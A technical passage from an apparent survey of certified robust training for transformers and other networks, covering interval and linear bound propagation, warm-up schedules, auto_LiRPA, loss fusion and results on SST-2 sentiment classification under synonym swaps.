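$$\overline{L}(c) = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log\big(1+e^{-c\,\underline{m}_i}\big), \qquad \overline{L}'(0) = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\underline{m}_i$$

This function is convex in c. If the average lower bound on the margin is negative, the loss is above ln 2 for every c > 0, so no rescaling of the network achieves a lower loss than a constant output. To do better, training has to find features whose average margin on unchanged inputs exceeds the average gap between the margin and its lower bound. Mixing in the ordinary loss with weight κ, as Gowal and colleagues did, multiplies the gap in this condition by 1 − κ, so at κ = 1/2 the average margin only has to exceed half the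 average gap.

A transformer can also partly collapse. If the query or key matrix shrinks to zero, every attention score becomes exactly zero, and softmax no longer loosens the bounds. Every token then gets the weight 1/n, so attention only averages the values. If the value matrix shrinks to zero, the attention layer contributes nothing, and the residual connection passes each word's vector on unchanged. Neither change necessarily ruins accuracy on short film reviews, because individual words often reveal the verdict. The gradients above make it plausible that certified training drives transformers towards such solutions, but this is conjecture.

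The measured cases of collapse come from simpler networks than transformers. *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments on networks with one hidden layer, trained to tell handwritten twos from fives. ε stayed fixed for all 70 passes through the data instead of increasing gradually. At ε = 0.04, the training error stayed far from zero even with 80,000 hidden neurons. At larger ε, it rose to nearly 50%, the error rate of random guessing.

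Convolutional networks have a milder version of this problem. In *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) found that IBP training tends to make ReLU neurons inactive, meaning they output zero for every permitted change to the input. An inactive neuron has a zero-width interval, which tightens the bounds, but it carries no information. Without batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron using statistics from a batch of examples, about 91% of the neurons were inactive after training.

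Training can also tighten the bounds without switching neurons off. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) defines tightness as the exact width of the output range divided by the width that IBP computes. For a network of two linear layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂, this compares |W₂W₁| with |W₂||W₁|. At random initialisation, tightness falls polynomially with the network's width and exponentially with its depth. It reaches 1 only if, for each input-output pair, all paths through the hidden neurons contribute with the same sign.

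In a product of two 64 × 64 matrices with no zero entries, that condition leaves only 127 of the 4,096 signs free. Mao and colleagues found that IBP training moved ReLU networks almost to full tightness, and they attribute the loss of clean accuracy to this restriction. Training without IBP barely changed the tightness. Transformers also contain such pairs of matrices. If the attention weights stay fixed, a head multiplies each word's vector by a value matrix and then by an output matrix, with no ReLU in between. IBP training should therefore push the signs in these matrices towards the same restriction, in addition to the difficulties that softmax adds.

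There is little direct evidence for transformers. Xu and colleagues used IBP to train one-layer transformers that reached a clean accuracy of about 78%, with little variation between random seeds, so total collapse is avoidable at that size. One cannot tell from accuracy alone whether the attention weights had become flat.

### Growing the perturbation from zero

Warm-up makes the condition for escaping a constant output easier to meet by starting with little or no perturbation. With no perturbation, the gap between the margin and its lower bound is zero, so any useful feature lowers the loss immediately. Suppose that the average margin is 3 and the average gap at full perturbation is 20. If training starts at full perturbation, shrinking the output reduces the loss more than growing the weights does. If the gap is only 2 at a tenth of the perturbation, larger weights reduce the loss, and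 the network can keep what it has learned while it gradually narrows its bounds.

For images, warm-up increases ε. For text, Xu and colleagues move each substitute towards the original word, which for interval bounds has the same effect as Jia and colleagues' scaling of the box:

$$e(\hat w)\;\leftarrow\;\epsilon\, e(\hat w)+(1-\epsilon)\,e(w)$$

Here w is the original word, ŵ is the word that may replace it, and ε is a number that rises linearly from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the data. In the earlier example, "good" has the embedding (1, 3) and "fine" has (3, 1). At ε = 0.1, "fine" moves to (1.2, 2.8), and each side of the box shrinks from 2 to 0.2. The moved embeddings do not correspond to words, so until ε reaches 1 the certified loss bounds the effect of artificial changes but not of complete synonym swaps.

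Starting training with a small ε helps attention more than it helps an affine layer, because the radius of a product shrinks faster than the radii of its factors. The score intervals also start narrow, where both softmax bounds have useful slopes. Training can then make the queries and keys less sensitive before ε reaches its full value. If ε rises faster than the network adapts, the score intervals widen into the region where the softmax bounds are flat, and the gradient vanishes.

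A warm-up that allows one substitution at first and more later would change nothing with IBP, because IBP's bounds for a transformer do not depend on how many substitutions are allowed.

The increase in ε often starts slowly. On images, Shi and colleagues raise ε exponentially for the first quarter of the warm-up and linearly after that, so that it stays small while the network is least stable. Warm-up on images also used to be very long. Xu and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data without any perturbation, 800 while increasing it, and about 1,000 more at full size. Shi and colleagues regard such a warm-up as a slow, computationally heavy search for good starting weights, which suggests starting from better ones.

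### Clipping, initialisation and normalisation

*Gradient clipping* limits the damage from a single bad step. If the gradient's length exceeds a threshold, training scales the whole gradient down to that length. Xu and colleagues use a threshold of 10 for their transformers. Clipping doesn't change the gradient's direction, so a gradient that points towards shrinking the network still does. It also can't restore a gradient that has become too small. If the values contribute a gradient of length 1,000 and the queries one of 0.01, clipping at 10 leaves the queries with 0.0001.

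Xu and colleagues train with Adam, which somewhat reduces the problem of vanishing gradients because it divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. A small but consistent gradient therefore still produces a step of normal size, and vanishing gradients matter mainly when they are much smaller than the noise. Adam's running averages also make gradient clipping more useful, since without it one batch with exploding bounds would distort the step sizes for many later batches.

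Shi and colleagues address the explosion at its source. For an affine layer with n inputs that follows a ReLU, they compute the expected growth of the interval width from one layer to the next:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}(\Delta_i)}{\mathbb{E}(\Delta_{i-1})}=\frac n2\,\mathbb{E}\,|W_i|$$

Here Δ is the distance between the bounds. The widely used Xavier uniform initialisation gives a growth factor of √n/4, which is 6 for a layer with 576 inputs and about 45 for one with 32,768. The proposed remedy draws the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n, which makes the expected growth factor 1.

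They combined this initialisation with batch normalisation after every layer and two extra penalties during warm-up. One penalty applies when the average interval in a layer is more than twice as wide as the input interval, and the other applies when active and inactive neurons are out of balance. The table gives their average results over five runs of a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, trained for 160 passes through the data.

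| Changes to plain IBP training | Clean accuracy | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| none | 42.92% | 30.57% |
| batch normalisation after every layer | 46.20% | 32.99% |
| batch normalisation and new initialisation | 45.41% | 32.37% |
| batch normalisation and both penalties | 47.55% | 33.66% |
| all of these | 48.28% | 34.42% |

Batch normalisation helped the most, and the new initialisation helped only in combination with the penalties. The complete recipe raised verified accuracy by almost four points over plain IBP on the same schedule. It also cut total training compute by a factor of 20 to 60 compared with the best earlier methods.

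It is uncertain how much of this would carry over to transformers. An affine layer has one growth factor, fixed by its weights, but the growth in an attention score also depends on the size of the queries and keys and on the width of the intervals, so no choice of initial weights can hold it at 1 throughout warm-up. Shi and colleagues also note that a residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, doubles the width even when the layer itself has a growth factor of 1, and they suggest halving the weights that follow. A transformer block has two residual connections, so without that correction the width would, by this reckoning, grow fourfold per block, or about 17 million times over twelve blocks.

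Normalisation is even harder to transfer to transformers. In certified training, batch normalisation computes its mean and standard deviation from the unperturbed inputs, so they don't vary with the perturbation and the bounds pass through as in any affine layer. Layer normalisation computes its standard deviation from the perturbed vector, which is why Xu and colleagues trained their transformer without dividing by it. But that division also keeps the values at a fixed scale. Shi and colleagues warn that without batch normalisation, training may satisfy their penalty on wide intervals trivially, by making the network's outputs small. A transformer without the division lacks the same safeguard, so the penalty could push it towards a constant output.

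### What the convergence theorem assumes

There is a proof that IBP training can succeed, but only for a very restricted network. Wang and colleagues consider two classes and one hidden layer of m neurons:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{r=1}^{m}a_r\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_r\cdot x)$$

The output weights a_r are randomly set to 1 or −1 and stay fixed, so training changes only the vectors w_r, which are initialised from a normal distribution. Gradient descent takes infinitely small steps. All inputs are non-negative, and no permitted changes can make any two training examples parallel. If ε is small enough and m large enough, then with high probability training reaches a point where IBP proves every training example robust.

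The proof tracks the lower bounds on the margins during training. A matrix describes how much a training step that improves one example's bound also changes the others. As long as the matrix's smallest eigenvalue stays away from zero, the certified loss falls exponentially. In a wide network, each weight vector only has to move a little, so few ReLUs switch on or off and the matrix hardly changes. Once the total loss is below ln 2, every example has a positive lower bound on its margin.

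Width has a drawback that is absent from ordinary training. Write N for the number of training examples, d for the input dimension and η for the permitted probability of failure. The certified loss at the start is then of order

$$\frac{N\sqrt m\,d\,\epsilon}{\eta}+\frac N\eta$$

With ε = 0 only the second term remains, and extra neurons simply help. With ε > 0 the starting loss grows with √m, as fast as the benefit of the extra neurons. If ε is too large, no width is sufficient for the proof. The steps of the proof require

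$$\epsilon < C\,\frac{\eta^2\lambda_0^2}{d^{2.5}N^4}$$

where C does not depend on the width, and λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of the expected matrix at initialisation. (The theorem as printed has N³ here, and a plus sign in its condition on the width where the derivation gives a minus.) For images of 784 pixels and 10,000 training examples, the denominator exceeds 10²³, so the guarantee covers only perturbations far too small to matter in practice.

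The central step of the argument fails for attention. In the theorem's network, the gradient for each neuron is simple because the ReLU is either off or passes on the input with each entry shifted by ε. The gradient for a query matrix contains the keys, which also change during training, and it depends on the slopes of the softmax bounds and on which interval corners currently set the bounds of each product. Keeping a ReLU pattern nearly fixed does not control any of these. Training a transformer also changes all its layers at once, and its embeddings contain negative numbers. The synonym lists fix the size of the boxes, so the boxes are as small as the theorem needs only if they are artificially shrunk.

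The theorem also does not cover warm-up, because it assumes that ε stays constant throughout training. Its conditions are sufficient for convergence but not necessary, since image classifiers train successfully at perturbations far beyond its limit when ε grows slowly enough.

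## Adding linear bounds to the training loss

IBP is loosest early in training, before the network has adapted to it, and a loose loss does the most harm at that stage. Linear bounds are usually tighter there, so including them in the loss may help a network through warm-up. Until 2020 this was impractical for transformers, because researchers derived and programmed linear bounds by hand for one architecture at a time. Xu and colleagues automated the work in auto_LiRPA, much as earlier software had automated the computation of gradients. (LiRPA stands for "linear relaxation based perturbation analysis", their name for methods that use linear bounds.)

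### A network as a graph of operations

auto_LiRPA represents a network as a graph. Each node is one operation, such as a matrix multiplication or a ReLU, and arrows connect it to the nodes whose results it uses. The library needs one local rule for each type of operation, namely a pair of linear functions of the operation's inputs that bound its output from below and above. For an affine layer, the layer itself serves as both functions. For a ReLU whose input z may lie anywhere between l < 0 and u > 0, the rule is

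$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l), \qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1$$

The upper bound is the straight line through the ReLU's values at l and u. Any slope α between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower bound.

Backward mode chains these rules together, starting at the output. To find a lower bound on the output h_o, the algorithm maintains an inequality of the form

$$h_o \;\ge\; \sum_i A_i\,h_i + d$$

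where the h_i are the values of nodes, the A_i are coefficients and d is a constant. At the start, the right-hand side is just h_o. The algorithm then takes a node on the right and replaces it with its local bound, which is a linear function of the nodes before it. If the node's coefficient is positive, it uses the lower bound. If the coefficient is negative, it uses the upper bound, because multiplying by a negative number reverses an inequality. Each replacement can only lower the right-hand side, so the inequality remains true. The process ends when only the network's inputs remain, and a mirror-image calculation gives the upper bound.

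For a plain chain of affine layers and ReLUs, *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) writes the coefficients of the lower bound as a recurrence:

$$A^{(i)} = A^{(i+1)}\,D^{(i)}\,W^{(i)}$$

W is the layer's weight matrix, and D is a diagonal matrix holding the slopes of the ReLU bounds. Positive and negative contributions can cancel in the recurrence because it uses W itself, whereas IBP uses the absolute values |W|.

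In a transformer's first block, each word's vector feeds the queries, the keys, the values and the residual connection, so coefficients for that vector arrive along several paths. The algorithm must add them up before it replaces the vector's node. Otherwise, it would use a separate worst case for each contribution, even when the contributions should cancel. auto_LiRPA therefore counts the unprocessed operations that use each node and processes the node only when that count reaches zero.

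In the last step, the algorithm finds the smallest value of the remaining linear function over the perturbation set. For a box with centre x₀ and radius ε, every input moves to whichever end of its interval lowers the function, which gives

$$\underline h_o = A x_0 + d - \epsilon\sum_k |A_k|$$

auto_LiRPA's *Quick Start* does all this in a few lines of code, which wrap a PyTorch model, define the perturbation and request bounds. The bounds that auto_LiRPA returns are differentiable, so gradient descent can change the network's weights to tighten them.

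### A small network worked by hand

Xu and colleagues illustrate the method with a network of two inputs and two hidden layers:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1+x_2), \qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(-3x_1+4x_2)$$

$$y=-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(4h_1-2h_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(2h_1+h_2)$$

The input x₁ lies between −2 and 2, and x₂ between −1 and 3. IBP bounds h₁ between 0 and 7 and h₂ between 0 and 18. The input to the left-hand ReLU in the formula for y then lies between −36 and 28, and the input to the right-hand one between 0 and 32. The lower bound on y is therefore −2 × 28 + 0 = −56, and the upper bound is 0 + 32 = 32.

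For the backward lower bound, the left-hand ReLU has a negative coefficient, so it needs its upper line, which is 0.4375z + 15.75 on the interval from −36 to 28. The right-hand ReLU never receives a negative input and changes nothing. Substituting gives

$$y \;\ge\; -0.875\,(4h_1-2h_2)-31.5+(2h_1+h_2) \;=\; -1.5\,h_1+2.75\,h_2-31.5$$

Here h₁ arrives along two paths, with coefficients −3.5 and +2, which add up to −1.5. IBP cannot combine them. Its bound of −56 assumes that h₁ is 7 in one place and 0 in the other. One more round of substitution, with zero as the lower bound on h₂, gives

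$$y \;\ge\; -1.75\,x_1-0.875\,x_2-35.875 \;\ge\; -42$$

| Method | Lower bound on y | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | −56 | 32 |
| Forward mode | −56 | 24.3 |
| Backward mode | −42 | 24.3 |
| Exact range | −33 | 18.9 |

Forward mode, also in the table, works from input to output and computes linear bounds in x₁ and x₂ for every neuron. It improves the upper bound but not the lower one. It bounds the last two ReLUs separately before combining them, so it never adds the two coefficients of h₁ together.

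Xu and colleagues use α = 0 in this example. CROWN instead sets α to 1 when u is larger than |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the ReLU and its lower line. On this network, with the same intermediate intervals, CROWN's choice gives a lower bound of −66, which is worse than IBP's. With α = 0, the bounds for a ReLU network are never looser than IBP's, because the lower line matches the lower limit IBP uses and the upper line never exceeds IBP's constant upper limit. Xu and colleagues suggest α = 0 for training ReLU networks.

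### Products and softmax

Attention needs a local rule for the product of two uncertain numbers. Shi and colleagues bound the product xy between two planes:

$$l_y x+l_x y-l_x l_y \;\le\; xy \;\le\; u_y x+l_x y-l_x u_y$$

Suppose x lies between l_x and u_x, and y between l_y and u_y. The product of two non-negative numbers is non-negative, so expanding (x − l_x)(y − l_y) ≥ 0 gives a plane that bounds xy from below, and expanding (x − l_x)(u_y − y) ≥ 0 gives one that bounds it from above. Shi and colleagues prove that no other valid plane has a smaller average gap to the product, although one other plane on each side does equally well. An earlier method for recurrent networks searched for such planes by gradient descent, which is far too slow for the many products in attention.

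For a single product, the planes are worse than intervals. Take the earlier query entry between −1 and 2 and key entry between −3 and 1. The four-corner rule gives the exact range, −6 to 3, but the planes only limit the product to between −10 and 6. They become useful when two products share a factor, as two attention scores of the same token do. In the two-token example with changes of ±0.5, the query q lies between 0.5 and 1.5, the first key k₁ between 1.5 and 2.5, and the second key k₂ between −0.5 and 0.5. The lower plane for the first score and the upper plane for the second give

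$$s_1-s_2 \;\ge\; (1.5q+0.5k_1-0.75)-(0.5q+0.5k_2-0.25) \;=\; q+0.5\,(k_1-k_2)-0.5$$

The smallest value of the right-hand side is 0.5, which is exactly the smallest possible difference between the scores. The intervals had allowed the scores to be equal.

Softmax does not need a rule of its own, because an attention weight is built from simpler operations:

$$p_{ij} = e^{s_{ij}}\cdot\frac{1}{\sum_t e^{s_{it}}}$$

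The exponential curves upwards, so it lies below the straight line between its endpoints and above any of its tangents. The sum is affine and needs no approximation. The reciprocal of a positive number also curves upwards, so it can be bounded the same way. The two planes then bound the product of the exponential and the reciprocal.

The tangent to the exponential must be chosen carefully because it can fall below zero, even though the exponential never does. If the lower bound on the sum reached zero, the reciprocal of the sum would have no upper bound. The tangent at the point d is e^d(s − d + 1), which is positive at the lower end l of the interval only if d < l + 1. Shi and colleagues normally set d to the midpoint of the interval, but use a value just below l + 1 when the interval is wide. If the interval for the sum comes from IBP, it is positive regardless of d.

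Splitting softmax into parts loosens the bounds, as the two-token example at ±0.1 shows. The bounds below are for the first attention weight, with the two scores treated as independent inputs.

| Method | Bounds on the first attention weight |
|---|---|
| Intervals, one operation at a time | 0.49 to 1.57 |
| Linear bounds, one operation at a time | 0.78 to 1.22 |
| The interval formula for softmax as a whole | 0.83 to 0.92 |

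The linear bounds allow a weight above 1 and are looser than the interval formula of Jia and colleagues. But they are functions of the scores, and therefore of the words, so terms can cancel later in the network, which is impossible with intervals. We cannot tell from the planes and tangents alone which effect is larger. On Xu and colleagues' ordinarily trained transformer, linear bounds verified most of the sentences and IBP almost none, so cancellation evidently had a much larger effect.

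### Intervals inside, linear bounds at the output

Every local rule for a nonlinear operation needs an interval for each of the operation's inputs, such as [l, u] for the ReLU. CROWN finds these intervals with backward mode too, by treating each intermediate neuron as the output and substituting back to the input. The number of backward calculations therefore grows with the number of neurons. The one-layer transformer of Xu and colleagues has four attention heads and takes sentences of up to 32 tokens, so up to 4 × 32 × 32 = 4,096 attention scores each need an interval.

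Shi and colleagues timed backward and forward bound propagation on small transformers when computing certified radii for changes to one word. Backward mode throughout took between 140 and 181 seconds. Using forward mode inside the attention layers and backward mode elsewhere took 24 to 27 seconds and gave almost the same radii (0.946 instead of 0.947 on the Yelp reviews, for example). Forward mode alone took 12 to 15 seconds, but the radius fell to 0.599. These timings are for verifying a finished network. Training needs new bounds for every sentence at every step, so even 12 seconds would be far too long.

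Another problem with forward mode is that it stores many coefficients when the input is text. Each bound on a neuron needs one coefficient for every input number that can change. If every word in a 32-word sentence can change and each word is a vector of 64 numbers, each neuron needs 2,048 coefficients for its lower bound and another 2,048 for its upper bound.

IBP+backward avoids both drawbacks. It computes intervals with IBP, then runs a single backward pass over them. CROWN-IBP did this for image classifiers, and IBP+backward extends it to any graph that auto_LiRPA can handle. In the small ReLU network, IBP's intervals are enough to obtain the same backward bounds of −42 and 24.3.

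In a transformer, the saving can make the bounds much looser, because the tightness of each local rule depends on the width of its interval. Suppose IBP puts an attention score between −10 and 10. The upper line for its exponential then passes through e¹⁰, or about 22,000, at a score of 10, and is still at about 11,000 at a score of zero, where the true value is 1. The backward pass can cancel terms between such lines, but it cannot bring the lines closer to the curve. IBP+backward therefore keeps some of IBP's looseness at every nonlinear operation, and the problem should grow with depth as the intervals widen. No one has measured how quickly this happens during transformer training.

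### The loss as the output node

IBP+backward still requires a lot of computation when there are many classes. A classifier with K classes has K − 1 margins, and backward mode has to carry a separate set of coefficients for each, so it takes about K times as much computation as an ordinary pass. Xu and colleagues remove this factor of K with *loss fusion*, which makes the loss the output node of the graph.

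In terms of the margins m_j, the cross-entropy loss is the logarithm of a single number S:

$$L=\log S, \qquad S = 1+\sum_{j\ne y}e^{-m_j}$$

Backward mode can bound S from above directly. IBP first gives an interval for each margin. Over that interval, a straight line bounds the exponential from above, so S is at most a linear function of the margins, and backward mode continues substituting from there back to the input. Because the logarithm is increasing, the logarithm of the upper bound on S is an upper bound on the worst loss. Backward mode now has only one number to bound, however many classes there are, and the computation grows no faster with the number of classes than that of an ordinary pass.

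Loss fusion requires an upper bound on S, because a lower bound would not limit how large the loss can be. In the main text, Xu and colleagues' theorem about loss fusion calls the bound a lower bound and uses the symbol for one, but the proof in the appendix correctly uses the upper bound.

Loss fusion can also tighten the certified loss. Suppose that there are two wrong classes, with margins 2 + x and 2 − x, where x lies between −1 and 1. Each margin can fall to 1, but never both at once. Bounding the margins separately ignores this and gives

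$$\log(1+2e^{-1})\approx 0.55$$

With fusion, the same straight line bounds both exponentials over the interval from 1 to 3. When the two bounds are added, x cancels, and the result is

$$\log(1+e^{-1}+e^{-3})\approx 0.35$$

This is exactly the worst loss. Xu and colleagues prove that fusion never gives a looser bound than bounding the margins separately, as long as both use the same margin intervals.

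In practice the intervals differ, because fusion takes them from IBP, while the older method uses backward mode to tighten the lower bound on each margin. If IBP puts both margins in the example between −1 and 5, the straight line has to span that wider interval, and the fused loss rises to about 1.32. The older method would still give 0.55 if backward mode found the correct lower bounds of 1. Fusion therefore always reduces computation but doesn't always give a tighter loss, a limit Xu and colleagues acknowledge in a remark after the proof.

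### The measured cost

Xu and colleagues measured training time and memory on image classifiers, using four graphics cards and a fixed batch size for each data set. The table gives their results as multiples of the time and memory used in ordinary training. ResNeXt and DenseNet are larger convolutional architectures, and Tiny-ImageNet contains photographs in 200 classes.

| Network and data | IBP, time / memory | IBP+backward without fusion, time / memory | IBP+backward with fusion, time / memory |
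|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 1.9 / 1.6 | 4.7 / 4.6 | 2.8 / 2.3 |
| ResNeXt, CIFAR-10 | 2.2 / 2.4 | 9.0 / 9.2 | 3.8 / 3.9 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 2.5 / 2.6 | out of memory | 4.1 / 4.2 |
| ResNeXt, Tiny-ImageNet | 2.1 / 1.6 | out of memory | 3.6 / 2.7 |

With fusion, linear bounds took roughly one and a half to two times as long as IBP. Fusion helps most with 200 classes. In a separate test, Xu and colleagues used the largest batch that fitted in memory for each method. Without fusion, the ResNeXt on Tiny-ImageNet could process only 12 images at a time and took 259 times as long as ordinary training, compared with 5.5 times as long with fusion. The CIFAR training code in auto_LiRPA's *Examples* includes fusion.

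These multiples may not hold for transformers, because attention has many more products and exponentials relative to its affine layers. Xu and colleagues report no timings for their text models. Loss fusion should save little on a two-class task, which has only one margin to bound.

### From linear bounds back to intervals

Experiments on images suggest that using tighter bounds throughout training is not best. Zhang and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on handwritten digits while ε rose from 0 to 0.3 over 60 passes through the data. They compared CROWN-IBP with an older method that trains on linear bounds alone, tracking the size of the second layer's weights. With the older method, the weights did not grow, and from about ε = 0.2 they began to shrink while the verified error rose. With CROWN-IBP, the weights kept growing, and the verified error did not rise significantly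 as ε reached 0.3. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that linear bounds restrict the network too strongly when the perturbation is large. The evidence comes from one layer of one network, and the conjecture does not explain why looser interval bounds would restrict the network less.

CROWN-IBP takes a weighted average of the IBP and linear lower bounds, and Xu and colleagues apply it to transformers. The weight β of the linear bound falls from 1 to 0 during warm-up, while ε rises to its full size. Halfway through a linear warm-up, for instance, the two bounds have equal weight, so if IBP gives a lower bound of −12 on the margin and backward mode gives a linear bound of −2, the loss uses −7.

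After warm-up, β stays at 0, so training uses only IBP. Xu and colleagues trained their text models for 10 passes through the data with the mixture and 15 more with IBP alone. Pure IBP also makes up about half of their long training run on CIFAR-10. During this phase, a network that began with linear bounds is trained on the same certified loss function as one that used IBP from the start, so any lasting advantage must come from its weights at the end of warm-up. This fits the idea that IBP is weakest at the beginning of training.

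The schedule also limits training time. The linear bounds are no longer needed once β reaches 0, so the time multiples for IBP+backward apply only to the warm-up.

### Counting substitutions with a dynamic programme

Linear bounds can respect a substitution budget, which IBP cannot do for a transformer. After backward substitution, the lower bound on the margin is a constant b plus a sum over the n positions in the sentence:

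$$b+\sum_{t=1}^{n}a_t\cdot e(\hat w_t)$$

Here ŵ_t is the word at position t after any substitution, e(ŵ_t) is its embedding, and a_t holds the coefficients for that position. Each position contributes a number, c_t(w) = a_t · e(w), which depends only on the word w at that position. The task is to find the lowest total when at most δ words may change.

Xu and colleagues solve it with a dynamic programme, which builds the answer up one word at a time. Let g_{i,j} be the lowest total for the first i words when exactly j of them have been replaced. Word i either stays the same or changes to its most harmful substitute:

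$$g_{i,j}=\min\Big(g_{i-1,j}+c_i(w_i),\;\; g_{i-1,j-1}+\min_{w'}c_i(w')\Big)$$

The minimum over w′ covers the permitted substitutes for word i. The calculation starts from g_{0,0} = b, and the final bound is the smallest g_{n,j} with j no larger than δ.

Take the review "really good film" with b = −1. The three original words contribute 0.5, 2.0 and 0.5, so the bound on the unchanged sentence is 2.0. Suppose that the most harmful substitutes are "truly" with 0.2, "fine" with 0.6 and "movie" with −0.4. The dynamic programme fills in this table from top to bottom:

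| Words processed | No change | One change | Two changes | Three changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| really | −0.5 | −0.8 | – | – |
| really good | 1.5 | 0.1 | −0.2 | – |
| really good film | 2.0 | 0.6 | −0.3 | −0.6 |

The programme gets the entry 0.6 by taking the lower of two totals. Keeping "film" after one earlier change gives 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, and changing "film" after no earlier change gives 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.1. The lower total comes from the sentence "really fine film". The margin stays positive with one substitution, which proves the prediction safe for δ = 1. With two substitutions the bound is −0.3, so the proof fails.

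Because the positions contribute independently, sorting the reductions gives the same answer. The substitutes lower the total by 0.3, 1.4 and 0.9, so for a budget of two we subtract the two largest, 1.4 and 0.9, from 2.0.

The last step also evaluates the linear function only at the embeddings of real words, so the other points in the box around them don't loosen the bound.

Plain IBP has no equivalent step, because at the margin it has only a lower and an upper bound, with no expression in which to count changed words. IBP+backward has part of the same problem, because its intermediate intervals still assume that every word can change and that each embedding can lie anywhere in its box. The budget therefore tightens only the final step. Forward mode can do better because it keeps a linear function of the words for every neuron and can apply the dynamic programme to each one.

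The training loss also stops depending on the budget when β reaches 0. Xu and colleagues point out that their usual schedule ends by training against any number of substitutions, even if the stated training budget is one. They therefore also trained models with β = 1 throughout, so that the loss depended on the budget until the end.

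## Results on sentiment classification and the accuracy they cost

Xu and colleagues ran the main test of this training method on a transformer, using SST-2, a standard collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. Certified training raised verified accuracy against six synonym swaps from 38.7% to 77.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 82.0% to 78.5%.

### The network and the permitted swaps

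The transformer is small, with one layer, four attention heads, a hidden size of 64 and a ReLU in its feed-forward part. Its layer normalisation does not divide by the standard deviation. Its vocabulary consists of the words that occur at least twice in the training data. It takes at most 32 tokens, so longer sentences are cut off.

The lists of substitutes come from the procedure of Jia and colleagues. The candidates for each word are its eight nearest neighbours in a word-vector space where synonyms are close together and antonyms far apart. A language model then scores the sentence with each candidate in place, and the candidate stays on the list only if the sentence's log-likelihood falls by no more than 5. If the logarithms are natural, the new sentence may be up to about 150 times less probable than the original, so the filter removes only fairly odd substitutes. It also checks each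 swap separately, so swaps that pass alone may read badly together.

Xu and colleagues tested budgets of one to six word swaps. For a sentence of 32 words with eight substitutes each, a budget of six allows about 240 billion versions. Most real sentences have far fewer, because many words have no acceptable substitute.

SST also has labels for the phrases inside each sentence. The first 20 of the 25 passes of certified training used these phrases as well as whole sentences, and the last five used only whole sentences. For a training budget of six, Xu and colleagues repeated training with five random seeds and reported the mean. The other results have no stated spread and appear to come from single runs.

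### Three and a half points of clean accuracy

The table gives all their transformer results as percentages of the test sentences. "Forward+backward" means forward mode for the intermediate neurons and backward mode for the output. "Linear to the end" is the variant that keeps β at 1.

| Training | Clean | Bounds in the test | δ = 1 | δ = 2 | δ = 3 | δ = 4 | δ = 5 | δ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
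| Ordinary | 82.0 | IBP | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Ordinary | 82.0 | forward | 60.6 | 47.1 | 40.5 | 36.8 | 35.6 | 35.0 |
| Ordinary | 82.0 | forward+backward | 65.0 | 51.2 | 44.5 | 41.3 | 39.2 | 38.7 |
| IBP, budget 1 | 78.7 | IBP | 76.9 | 76.9 | 76.9 | 76.9 | 76.9 | 76.9 |
| IBP+backward, budget 1 | 78.5 | IBP+backward | 77.3 | 77.2 | 77.1 | 77.1 | 77.1 | 77.1 |
| IBP+backward, budget 1, linear to the end | 79.2 | IBP+backward | 77.0 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 74.5 | 74.1 | 73.9 |
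| IBP, budget 6 | 78.4 | IBP | 76.6 | 76.6 | 76.6 | 76.6 | 76.6 | 76.6 |
| IBP+backward, budget 6 | 78.5 | IBP+backward | 77.4 | 77.4 | 77.4 | 77.4 | 77.4 | 77.4 |

Certified training with IBP+backward lowers clean accuracy by 3.5 points, from 82.0% to 78.5%, which adds about one mistake for every five the ordinary network makes. Verified accuracy is 1.1 points below clean accuracy, so the robustness proof succeeds for almost 99% of the sentences the certified network classifies correctly. For the ordinary network, the best bounds tested prove robustness for 47% of correctly classified sentences at six swaps.

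The true share of safe sentences lies between verified accuracy and clean accuracy, since a sentence that the network already gets wrong cannot count as safe. At six swaps, this range is 77.4% to 78.5% for the certified network and 38.7% to 82.0% for the ordinary one. The ordinary network could in principle be as robust as the certified one but harder to verify, so these figures can't establish that certified training doubled the network's robustness.

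An attack would give a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy, but Xu and colleagues report only clean and verified accuracy for these networks. For small budgets, running the network on every permitted version of each sentence would give the exact figure. A 32-word sentence has at most 256 versions with one swap and about 32,000 with two, which would take little compute for a network of this size.

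A similar experiment suggests that part of the gain comes from greater robustness. In *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN*, Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2024) checked every permitted version of SST-2 sentences on another one-layer transformer. They found 63.3% of the sentences safe after ordinary training and 72.7% after certified training, although their perturbation set also allowed duplicated words. If the same holds here, certified training makes the transformer somewhat more robust and much easier to verify.

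### The LSTM loses more

Xu and colleagues ran the same experiment on a one-layer bidirectional LSTM, also with a hidden size of 64. The table compares the two architectures for a training budget of six. The figures after ± are standard deviations over the five seeds.

| Result | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, ordinary training | 82.0% | 84.9% |
| Clean accuracy, IBP training | 78.4 ± 0.34% | 79.8 ± 1.09% |
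| Verified accuracy at δ = 6, IBP training | 76.6 ± 0.30% | 76.2 ± 1.67% |
| Clean accuracy, IBP+backward training | 78.5 ± 0.08% | 79.4 ± 1.47% |
| Verified accuracy at δ = 6, IBP+backward training | 77.4 ± 0.19% | 76.6 ± 1.42% |

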